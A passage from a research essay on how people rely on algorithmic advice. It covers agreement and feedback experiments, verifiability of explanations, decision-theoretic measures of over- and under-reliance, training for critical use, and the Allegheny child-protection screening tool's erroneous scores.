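In the third experiment, all three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more often when the participant felt sure, as an adviser with the same biases would. Participants trusted this adviser least when they received feedback and most when they did not, although without feedback its lead over one of the other two could have been due to chance. It was also the least informative of the three, because it tended to agree when participants least needed support.

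### Why agreement sometimes has little effect

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, expected to find that people defer to algorithms that agree with them, but mostly did not. They analysed 493 people who predicted from short profiles whether defendants would be re-arrested within three years. The researchers used two models with almost the same overall accuracy, 66%. In the first stage, participants saw 15 cases, including ten hard ones on which the models gave opposite answers. The researchers chose which model's prediction to show for each hard case, so they could make the tool match a participant's answer on nine, five or one of the ten.

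How often the tool had agreed with people earlier had no significant effect on how often their final predictions matched its predictions in 15 later cases. Among people who had seen no outcomes, those whose tool had agreed with them on five hard cases switched to its answer 9 percentage points more often than those whose tool had agreed on one. The evidence for this difference was weak, and agreement on nine cases did not increase reliance further. People who had seen no outcomes did become more confident in their own ability when the tool agreed with them more often.

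The agreement formula may explain why these results differ from Lu and Yin's. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so a perfect tool would agree with them 45% of the time, and one that guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement on these cases was almost no evidence of the tool's accuracy, so people were right not to give it much weight. Lu and Yin varied agreement on tasks where people felt sure and the popular answer was right 70% of the time.

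The experiments differed in other ways too. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the model was well calibrated and showed its estimated probability of re-arrest, so people could judge it by more than whether it agreed with them. They also divided the 493 people among 18 combinations of conditions, or about 27 in each, which makes small effects hard to detect. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw faces and heard voices, and people may treat a person who agrees with them differently from a program that does.

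### What people do with results when they get them

Fogliato and colleagues also told some participants, after each of the first 15 cases, whether the defendant had been re-arrested. This feedback made them rely less on the tool in later cases. Among people whose tool had agreed with them on one hard case, final predictions matched the tool in 76% of later cases without feedback and 66% with it.

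That may have been a reasonable response to the sample, although it looks like aversion after seeing errors. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a tool that switches between them will be right on about half of such cases unless the switching favours the better answer. People with feedback saw a tool that did little better than chance on two-thirds of the cases, and they could not see its 66% accuracy on ordinary defendants. Workers who hear results only for difficult or contested cases would get a similarly poor impression of a tool.

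Feedback had the opposite effect in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that a couple who had met through speed dating would go on a second date, then revised the estimate after seeing an AI prediction. The model was right about 79% of the time. Some people also saw charts of the facts that most influenced the model's predictions, and some learned the real outcome after each revised estimate.

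Outcome feedback raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller, inconsistent effects. But in one experiment, feedback improved accuracy only about half as much as it increased reliance. In the other, the improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ahn and colleagues found that extreme revisions were one reason. With feedback, the share of revised estimates that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Suppose someone first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 70%, and they settle on 90%. They have moved 50 points when the AI's prediction was only 30 points away, so their weight of advice is 50/30, or 1.67. This raises the average as if they had trusted the AI more. The real outcome is always yes or no, so people who see outcomes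 may decide that 70% is too low. People also tended to move away from the AI's prediction after following it on a case where it did worse than their own first estimate, which resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding.

| Experiment | What people learned | How people could rely on the model | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The model's errors, case by case | One choice covering ten cases | Fell |
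| Lu and Yin, second experiment | Overall accuracy of 50% or 80% | Case by case | Higher at 80% than at 50% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Results for 15 cases, ten of them hard | Case by case | Fell |
| Ahn and colleagues | The outcome after each estimate | Case by case, by any amount | Rose on average, with more extremes |

Results can therefore raise or lower reliance, depending partly on how good the tool looks in the cases people see. Whether people can reject individual forecasts may also matter. Ahn and colleagues' participants could do so, but participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment could not, even if they thought the model was usually good but sometimes badly wrong.

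Feedback can also tempt people to try to beat a rule they would do better to follow. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people judged from three grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a rule that was right 70% of the time and warned some of them that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Most people departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it, and feedback made them depart from it more.

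Liang and colleagues got better results by giving people information about their own skill as well as the tool's. Participants knew that an algorithm was right 70% of the time, and training and summary feedback helped them judge how well they did alone. On easy images they were typically right about 95% of the time, and on hard ones about 52%. People learned to ignore the algorithm on the easy images and use it on the hard ones. If half the images are easy, the expected scores are:

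own judgement throughout: (95% + 52%) / 2 = 73.5%

algorithm throughout: 70%

algorithm on hard images only: (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5%

A worker could use this strategy without seeing the result of any current case. But somebody would first have to measure both accuracies on past cases with known answers, and the worker would have to recognise which cases are hard.

### Checking the answer itself

People can check some answers directly, which makes the adviser's record much less important. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. In the paper's main example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must trust the tool or solve the maze, but if the tool also draws the path, the person can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall.

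Checking can make even a poor tool useful. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time can recognise every correct answer from a tool, and works alone on the rest. If the tool is right 10% of the time, and its successes are no more common on easy cases than on hard ones, the person's accuracy rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

With a tool that is right 70% of the time, it rises to 94%. Without a way to check, a sensible person would ignore the first tool and would struggle to benefit from the second, which is less accurate than they are.

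The paper compares 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and people with the AI failed to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three others, people with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, without an explanation. In the remaining five, the explanations let people verify the answer, and people with the AI outperformed both every time.

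The pattern is striking, but the paper's two researchers sorted the explanations into types after the results were known. All five successes also came from mazes or question-answering tasks, so some other feature of these tasks might explain why people did well.

Later studies mostly fit the argument. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, charts of influential facts had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment, explanations did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. These results show that explanations often fail but don't establish that verifiability is the reason. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people could check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* proposes one, in which a tool identifies the nearest of three maze exits. The paper predicts that drawing the shortest path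 to each exit will help, but that drawing only the path to the exit the tool chose won't help much, because the person still has to find the other two paths.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, because engaging with the reasoning can improve their practice. An explanation might teach a doctor something useful for later patients even if it doesn't help verify the current diagnosis. But if nobody finds out whether the diagnoses were right, a doctor could also learn a mistaken habit from a persuasive explanation.

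### Why a risk score is harder to check than a proof

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. If an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. To rely on the result, a mathematician needs to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. They don't need to know how often the system has been right before or whether it usually agrees with them. Confirming the statement still takes judgement, because a valid proof is no use to them if it proves the wrong statement.

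A risk score offers no equivalent. Suppose the Allegheny tool gives a family a score of 20 and lists the past reports that raised it. The list shows where the score came from, but the screener can't tell from it whether the child is in danger. Even the later outcome won't fully settle the question, because a child with an estimated 30% risk of removal may or may not be removed, and neither result proves the estimate wrong. Only the results of many similar cases can show whether 30% was about right.

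The screener can still check some of the information behind the score. If one of the reports concerned a different child, the score rests on a mistake, and the screener can discover this without waiting two years. An explanation can expose other obvious errors, as when a program that looks for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. But *In Search of Verifiability* points out that explanations rarely reveal errors this clearly. A tool may also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason that leads someone to reject a right one. Passing these checks is therefore only weak evidence that the score is sound.

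Advice about medical images is harder to check than advice about mazes, but easier to check than risk scores. If a tool marks a suspected tumour, a radiologist can look at the spot again. Sometimes it will clearly be a tumour or a fold of skin, but in borderline cases the radiologist will still be unsure.

### Radiologists who questioned the output

Whether people check advice also depends on whether they have time. The team that studied how hospital managers chose between imaging tools also observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a large American hospital (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*). One department diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer, and one assessed children's bone age.

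In all three, the tools at first made radiologists less certain. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons. Radiologists can ask a colleague who disagrees with them what the colleague saw, but they had nobody to ask about the tools' results.

Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses. They related each result to their own reading of the case and tried to reconcile the two when they differed, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". They were willing to change their minds, but not merely because the tool's result differed from theirs. These practices took considerable effort, and the radiologists were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments either regularly ignored the tool's results or accepted them without much thought.

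Neither habit separates good advice from bad. Questioning the results makes it possible to do better but doesn't guarantee it, because a radiologist can think hard about a result and still reach the wrong conclusion. A department's use of a tool's results also doesn't show that its diagnoses improved.

The time spent working through disagreements with a tool can add up quickly. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day, the tool disagrees on 15 of them, and each disagreement takes two minutes to work through. That takes half an hour a day. If the tool is right in only one disagreement in ten, the radiologist spends 20 minutes for each diagnosis that the tool could correct. A hospital might consider that time well spent for a missed lung cancer but too long for a bone age that is off by a few months. If it gives radiologists the tool but not the extra half hour, they may be able to finish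 the day's scans only by ignoring the tool's results or accepting them unexamined.

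## Judging reliance by expected accuracy instead of results

A radiologist who has no time to question every output of a diagnostic tool may still know how often the tool has been right on similar scans. Following it on that basis can be sensible even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, so whether the radiologist relied on the tool appropriately depends on whether we judge the decision or its outcome.

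*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Under a strategy-graded standard, the judgment depends only on whether following the advice offered the better chance of being right at the time. In Fok and Weld's example, a tool gives the same advice on two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under an outcome-graded standard, following the tool was right for one applicant and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

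### How grading by result penalises the best policy

Suppose a person and a tool disagree in 100 cases that all look alike, and the tool is right in 70 of them.

| How often the person follows the tool | Right decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| In 70 cases chosen at random | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Never | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Always following the tool is the best policy here, but grading by outcome counts 30 cases of over-reliance under it. A manager who trained the person to resist the tool more often could cut that to 21, but the person would make 12 fewer right decisions. The total number of right decisions still ranks the three policies correctly. The mistake is treating each bad result as a failure of judgement. All three scoring methods that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 studies grade by result.

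Fok and Weld also ask what information people should use to estimate expected accuracy. If people know only the tool's overall record, the best they can do is always follow it or always ignore it, so they can never beat the tool alone or their own judgment alone, whichever is more accurate. They can do better by also considering the case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. They can also consider the advice itself. If a tool rarely raises false alarms, they can accept its alarms and scrutinise only its all-clears.

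### Two ways to lose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the strategy-graded standard into formulas in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They began with a contradiction in the usual scoring. When people with a tool do worse than the tool alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers often trace most of the errors to wrong advice that people accepted. For example, the imaginary participant in the four-way table over-relied on the tool twice as many times as they under-relied on it, yet would have scored higher by always following it.

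The framework treats each disagreement as a choice between the person's first judgement and the advice. It uses these quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the advice.
- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the expected score from always following the advice or from always keeping the first judgement, whichever is higher.
- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the expected score from choosing the better bet in every case, given everything the person can see.
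- Rₘ is the best expected score for anyone with the same reliance level as the person.
- B is the score that the person actually gets.

The ideal reliance level is the one that produces R. A person above it over-relies and a person below it under-relies. Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall from R into two parts, each measured against the possible gain from using both sources well:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

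discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a worker disagrees with the tool 100 times and can recognise two types of disagreement. The tool is right in 90% of the 50 type A cases and 40% of the 50 type B cases. Always following the tool gives 45 + 20 = 65 right decisions and never following it gives 5 + 30 = 35, so R₀ is the larger total, 65. Following it only on type A gives 45 + 30 = 75, so R is 75 and the possible gain is 10.

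| The worker follows the tool on | Reliance level | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A only | 50% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Type A and 30 random cases of type B | 80% | 69 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Everything | 100% | 65 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half the cases, chosen at random | 50% | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Type B only | 50% | 25 | 0 | 5.0 |

The worker who follows the tool at random relies on it at the ideal level but loses 2.5 times the possible gain. The worker who follows it in 80% of cases over-relies by definition but gets 19 more cases right. Three of these workers override the tool exactly half the time, and they score 75, 50 and 25.

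An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well someone uses advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with the example of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow it in two-thirds of cases could be right anywhere from a third of the time to all of the time.

Dividing by the possible gain can exaggerate a loss. If the tool were right on 49% of type B cases instead of 40%, the possible gain would fall from 10 cases to 1. The random follower would still get 50 cases right, but the discrimination loss would rise from 2.5 to 20.5. Researchers should report the number of cases lost alongside the ratio.

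### Old experiments, scored again

Guo and colleagues applied the formulas to three published experiments. In one, a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different amounts of help from an AI system. Participants would have been more accurate in almost every condition if they had always followed the AI. Because their own judgement could add little to the AI's advice, even the best possible combination of the two would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, and no explanation could have changed that.

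In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI. Together they did better than either did alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Designers could reduce that loss by helping people recognise where the AI fails, while lowering trust in general would do little good.

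The last experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, compared people who predicted re-arrests before seeing the advice with people who saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The new analysis found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

These results depend on how the analyst groups the cases. In the worked example, an analyst who never separates type A from type B gets a benchmark of 65, and one who does gets 75. An analyst who treats every case as its own type gets 100, but is again grading by result, because each type then has a single known result that makes the best choice obvious in hindsight. Guo and colleagues used this hindsight version for their main results because texts such as hotel reviews almost never repeat. They call it an upper bound, and it can make discrimination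 loss look larger than it is. They then grouped similar cases, checked the groups on held-out data, and reached the same conclusions.

### What the analyst still has to measure

To use the standard, an analyst needs the tool's accuracy on each type of case. A worker who relied on the overall figure of 65% in the worked example would follow the tool on every case and lose 10 right decisions. Measuring accuracy by type takes a lot of data. The test used earlier for delayed outcomes requires 194 resolved disagreements of type B alone to distinguish 40% from 50%.

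Accuracy must also be measured against the right outcome. Suppose a child-protection tool is equally accurate on type A whether we score it on removals or on children in danger. On type B, it is right about removal in 60% of disagreements but right about danger in only 40%. An analyst with records of removals would advise staff to follow the tool on both types, and the staff would then make 65 right decisions about danger instead of 75. This error would not show up in the formulas, because they take the outcome as given.

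### When accuracy is known only within a range

Now suppose we can tell from the records only that the tool's accuracy on type B is between 35% and 65%. Missing outcomes can produce a range like this, as they did for the loan officer's overrides.

| Tool's true accuracy on type B | Right decisions, following on A only | Right decisions, following on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 77.5 | 62.5 |
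| 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 65% | 62.5 | 77.5 |

The ideal reliance level is 50% if the true accuracy is below one half and 100% if it is above. A worker who overrides the tool on all of type B may be relying on it perfectly or far too little, and we can't tell which from the data. This follows from the framework's definitions, but Guo and colleagues don't claim it, and their three experiments all had a recorded answer for every case.

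The uncertainty matters only because the range includes 50%. If the tool's accuracy on type A were between 70% and 95%, the worker should still follow it on those cases. So the standard can be applied without exact rates, and it can settle whether to follow the tool on some types of case while leaving others open.

Staff still have to handle type B cases. A cautious manager could ask them to follow the tool in a random half of those cases, which gives an expected total of 70 whatever the true accuracy. This may also reveal outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models rely on imperfect partners, includes the value of such information in its standard. Under that standard, the best action minimises expected cost over all the stages of a task, so it may be best for a model to check a partner's work now because what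 it learns will help later. But the benchmark's scenarios specify the partners' performance rules and the costs, which few workplaces could do.

### Judgements between the two answers

The 2024 framework allows only two choices, the first judgement or the advice. That doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, removed this limit by asking how much a new piece of information could improve decisions if someone used it perfectly:

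added value = best expected score with the person's judgement and the new information − best expected score with the person's judgement alone

The formula can also measure what a person could add to a tool. In a set of videos that people judged to be genuine or fake, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who saw the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

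*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value advice would have if people used it perfectly from the value they actually get from it. It argues that an assistant should be judged by the value of its advice combined with the person's own information, not by the value of its advice alone. A tool that scores higher than another on a standard test can still help less if most of what it gets right is what people already knew.

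Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper tested this idea with 421 people who estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Two models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts whose meaning the researchers had disguised from participants, so it had more to add to what they knew. People's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with that model and 6.0 with the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the model that had more to add, error fell by 6.9 points when an explanation highlighted where it added something new, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation. The added value therefore measured how much the model could help people, who mostly missed that benefit until the new information was pointed out.

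### Rates that nobody gave the person

One objection is that people at work don't know a tool's accuracy on each type of case. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) accept much of this in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, arguing that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless they gave the person enough information to work out the best one. Of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

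In their main example, study participants decide whether to book flights. They know that a tool predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. Suppose the tool correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 50 of 100 flights are late, it flags 40 of them and 10 punctual flights, so 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 5 are late, it flags 4 of them and 19 punctual flights, so 17% of its warnings are correct. A participant who ignores a warning may have assumed that delays are rare, so the researcher has no grounds to call that under-reliance.

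The objection limits whom we can blame, but the benchmark is still useful. It measures how much better people could have done with the information they had, without assuming that they calculate like statisticians. If the worker with types A and B knows only that the tool is right in 65% of disagreements, the best policy is to follow it every time, and the benchmark for that worker is 65. The employer could prevent the loss of the other 10 cases by publishing the tool's accuracy for each type.

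Publishing the rates may not be enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual reasoning puzzles with an AI system.

| | Accepted correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| A calculated policy of selective automation | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

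The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw its probabilities did hardly better than if they had accepted every answer. The calculated policy accepted more wrong advice than they did but was still 9 points more accurate than they were, because it rejected so little good advice. A researcher who looked only at over-reliance would have preferred the people's decisions. No participants worked under the policy, though, so its accuracy shows what was possible rather than what a workplace would achieve.

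Sometimes there are no rates to publish because nobody can say what the right answer was. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) suggest testing whether a language model's recommendation stays the same as the question changes. They repeat the question, reword it without changing the decision, add detail to the situation, and then move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes when they repeat or reword the question gets the lowest grade, and one that stays the same throughout gets the highest. For all seven models tested, recommendations with higher grades tended to have more agreement among independent people, and the relationship was statistically significant for six.

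These tests can reveal when advice depends on the wording of a question, but they can't establish how often the advice is right. A model may give the same wrong recommendation every time, and people may agree with it for the same bad reasons.

### Disputed payoffs

The worked example counts every error equally, but people may disagree about which errors are worse, or about goals that a prediction omits. Suppose that in every disagreement the tool recommends investigating a family and the worker would not. If missing a child in danger is w times as bad as a needless investigation, following the tool on type B is better when

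0.4 × w > 0.6

that is, when w is more than 1.5. On type A, it is better when w is more than about 0.11. People who put w at 1 and at 5 would therefore agree about type A and disagree about type B. The standard doesn't tell them who is right, but it narrows the dispute to the cases where their values matter.

Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper extends this approach to whole sources of information. Doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a young patient and an old one, so a hospital choosing between tools might not have a single agreed payoff. The paper compares the tools at every threshold where a decision-maker might switch actions. If one tool offers at least as much value at every threshold, the hospital can prefer it without agreeing on a payoff. If the ranking changes between thresholds, someone has to decide which errors matter more.

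*Revealed Information* (2024) uses a record of bail decisions to identify which combinations of a judge's goals and prior beliefs about re-offending would make those decisions reasonable. This can rule out some combinations, but several may remain, and whether an override was sound could depend on which of them describes the judge.

### Facts the analyst lacks

A worker may also have information that the analyst doesn't. Suppose that in four of the type A disagreements the worker has heard something on the phone that shows the tool is wrong. The worker overrides the tool in those four cases and in all of type B, and gets 49 + 30 = 79 right.

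The worker's score of 79 beats the benchmark of 75, but their reliance level is 46%, below the analyst's ideal of 50%, so it counts as under-reliance under the definitions. The best expected score at 46% reliance, using only what the analyst knows, is 71.8. Discrimination loss is (71.8 − 79)/10 = −0.72. A negative loss should be impossible for someone with no extra information, so if it persists over many cases, it suggests the worker knows something missing from the data.

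Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers include the person's own prediction in the information they use to calculate the best decision. The 2024 framework does this, and it captures private facts to the extent that they change the person's first judgement. That isn't enough here, because the worker's first judgement differs from the tool's in all 100 cases and so doesn't distinguish the four calls from the rest. If the worker had also recorded being certain in those four, the analyst could treat confident disagreements as a separate type.

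Researchers can test whether such private knowledge exists by comparing cases that look the same in the data and checking whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome. If doctors admit one of two patients with identical records, and the admitted patient turns out to be the sicker one more often than chance would allow, the doctors must have noticed something the records don't show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applied a test of this kind to emergency doctors treating patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and concluded in favour of experts working with an algorithm, even where the algorithm is much more accurate than they are. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) explains that a person who is less accurate on average can still be useful if their judgement can improve the best algorithm that an organisation could realistically use.

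*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests what the missing facts are. It fitted simple decision rules to the bail decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas, and found that 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the judge, matched no good rule. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or details that the judge had mentioned but the data lacked.

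An analyst who graded those decisions from the data alone would have lacked some information in every sampled case. But people don't always use extra information well. In New York, judges' departures from their own usual pattern made their decisions worse on average. A worker's private information is therefore a reason to withhold judgment on a single override and to record what the worker knew at the time, but it isn't proof that the override was right.

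## Judging reliance by how the advice was weighed

A supervisor who withholds judgment on an override still has to decide what to tell the worker who made it. The outcome may be years away, and the tool's accuracy on that kind of case may be unknown. But the supervisor can ask how the worker reached the decision and, under a process-based standard, grade that reasoning whatever happens to the family afterwards.

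### Critical use

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, proposed such a standard for fields like social work, criminal justice and health care. They argue that many workplaces have no label that matches both what the AI predicts and what the decision-maker wants. Their alternative, critical use, centres on a person's ability to interpret a prediction in light of knowledge that the model lacks. For a hotline worker, that knowledge includes what the caller says, which is missing from the Allegheny tool's records.

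A randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening tested whether training can support critical use. Novices practised making decisions with an AI model, quickly and with no real family at risk. Their disagreements with the model came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they had learned when to rely on the model by using written accounts of the cases, which the model did not have.

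This is encouraging evidence that people can learn the skill quickly, but it shows only that novices became more like experienced workers, not that either group protects children well. If experienced workers tend to dismiss reports from former partners, a novice who learns to do the same will seem to have improved. Online participants also have no caseload and no analytics team counting their overrides.

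An experiment on child-maltreatment screening has no answer key, and researchers can measure more when one exists. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learned to diagnose cancer with AI help, and the researchers could score them against known diagnoses. The researchers expected AI to help most when people had it both in training and on the job, partly because people who already understand the task can better evaluate each prediction.

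*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) sketched some training exercises a year before the same team's work on critical use. It used backward design, a teaching method in which you first decide what people should be able to do, then how to test it, and only then plan the lessons. One aim was for workers to recognise cases where a model may be more or less reliable. In one exercise, they would decide old cases with the model's help and get immediate feedback. In another, they would guess the model's score and see how close they came.

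The team planned to let workers help choose the measures of success. It objected that scoring workers on the tool's own target assumes they should learn to act like the tool. The first exercise could have the same problem, because feedback on an old case has to come from some record. If the record shows only which children a court removed, workers will learn to predict removals.

### What a supervisor could ask

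Critical use is hard to grade as it stands, but it suggests questions that a supervisor could put to a worker after an override.

| Question | A good sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the worker know what the tool predicts? | They describe the score as the risk of removal within two years, not of danger tonight | The 2022 training plan, which found that workers had little chance to learn about the tool |
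| Did they identify a relevant fact that the tool lacked? | They name something the caller said | The definition of critical use |
| Did they avoid counting a fact twice? | They don't raise their estimate for earlier reports that are already in the score | Probability theory |
| Would their reason apply to similar cases? | They would accept it from a family they found less likeable | The principle of treating like cases alike |

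Counting a fact twice can change a decision. Suppose a tool puts a family's risk of removal at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, after doubling the odds because of three earlier reports. A worker who notices those reports in the file and doubles the odds again gets 4 to 3, or 57%. If the worker investigates whenever the risk is above 50%, the worker will investigate this family only because the reports were counted twice.

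New information should change the estimate. If the caller mentions something four times as common among families where no removal follows, the odds of removal fall from 2:3 (40%) to 1:6 (about 14%), and the worker has a good reason to override a recommendation to investigate.

A worker may also think the tool gives a fact too much weight, as some Allegheny workers thought it did with long histories with public services. Lowering the estimate for that reason isn't double counting, but the worker needs to know roughly how much weight the tool gives the fact.

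Any such list can become a form that people learn to fill in. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of how students evaluate AI-generated content, treats critical use as judging from several angles, while working, whether the content suits one's purpose. It presents its framework as more than a list of criteria and leaves how to assess the skill to future research. A worker can also decide on instinct and write a respectable reason afterwards, so a supervisor needs some tests that a well-written explanation alone can't pass.

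### Tests with a key to the advice

An agency may not know which children are in danger, but it can find out exactly what score its tool gives any file. It can therefore check answers about the tool's advice against the actual scores.

The score-guessing exercise uses this key. Suppose a worker guesses 8 for a teenager who has been missing school, and the tool gives 17 because of the family's history. A worker who keeps making this mistake doesn't realise how heavily the tool weighs that history, and so can't tell whether a worrying fact is already counted in the score. Guessing well shows that a worker understands the tool, but not that they know when to override it.

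A trainer could also plant mistakes by deleting two of a parent's convictions from the data, recalculating the score, and giving the worker the low score with the complete file. Half the files should have correct scores, so that a worker can't pass by doubting everything. If there are 20 faulty scores and 20 sound ones, a worker who questions 14 of the faulty scores and 4 of the sound ones can tell them apart, but a worker who questions 14 of each can't, although both caught the same number of mistakes.

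Nobody could responsibly plant wrong scores in real child-protection cases. In Allegheny County, a technical fault did it by accident.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

For more than a year after the tool's launch in August 2016, some of the county's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most pairs were the same or close, but some were far apart. A few differences had other causes, as when the county later identified a different person as the perpetrator.

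The researchers used reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that were about families with an open investigation. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

They first checked whether workers used the tool at all. Workers sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, but the mix of reports they sent changed. At the time, the tool labelled a report "mandatory" when a child's score for foster-care placement was 18 or more. Among reports that qualified for the label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

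Reports with the same displayed score had different chances of investigation depending on whether the score was right or wrong, so workers were not following the score blindly.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

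Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers clearly corrected for the error only at the top of the scale.

The figures for mandatory labels allow a rough estimate of how well workers told good advice from bad. If a quarter of the labels were mistaken (an assumed share), workers investigated (66 − 0.25 × 57) / 0.75 = 69% of the reports with correct labels, compared with 57% of those with mistaken labels, so they distinguished between the two, but only modestly. The 57% doesn't measure over-reliance, because workers would have investigated many of those families without any label.

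There is some evidence that the corrections were good. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Their decisions are useful support because they had visited the homes, but they worked in the same child-protection system as the hotline staff, and no one visited the families whom the hotline had turned away.

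The study's most important limit is that workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong, because they could look up the same records the tool was supposed to use. A worker who ignored the score and read the records would also have investigated more of the families with wrongly low scores. The change after the launch is evidence that workers did not ignore the tool altogether, but the steady investigation rate among reports that deserved the label suggests the displayed number had little influence on those decisions.

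The faults were also mistakes in the tool's inputs, which anyone with the full file can catch. Critical use requires the harder skill of recognising when a correctly calculated score is misleading because the model's data lacked a relevant fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people easily notice when software labels a dog as a cat, but are much less reliable at predicting which children are at risk. The correct score was also only a forecast from records, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right.

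Finally, the workers had learned their job before the tool arrived. The researchers ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would check the records as carefully. They also don't know whether a list of the facts behind each score would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. A controlled experiment could test both questions, using old cases with planted errors.

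### Consistency and blind review

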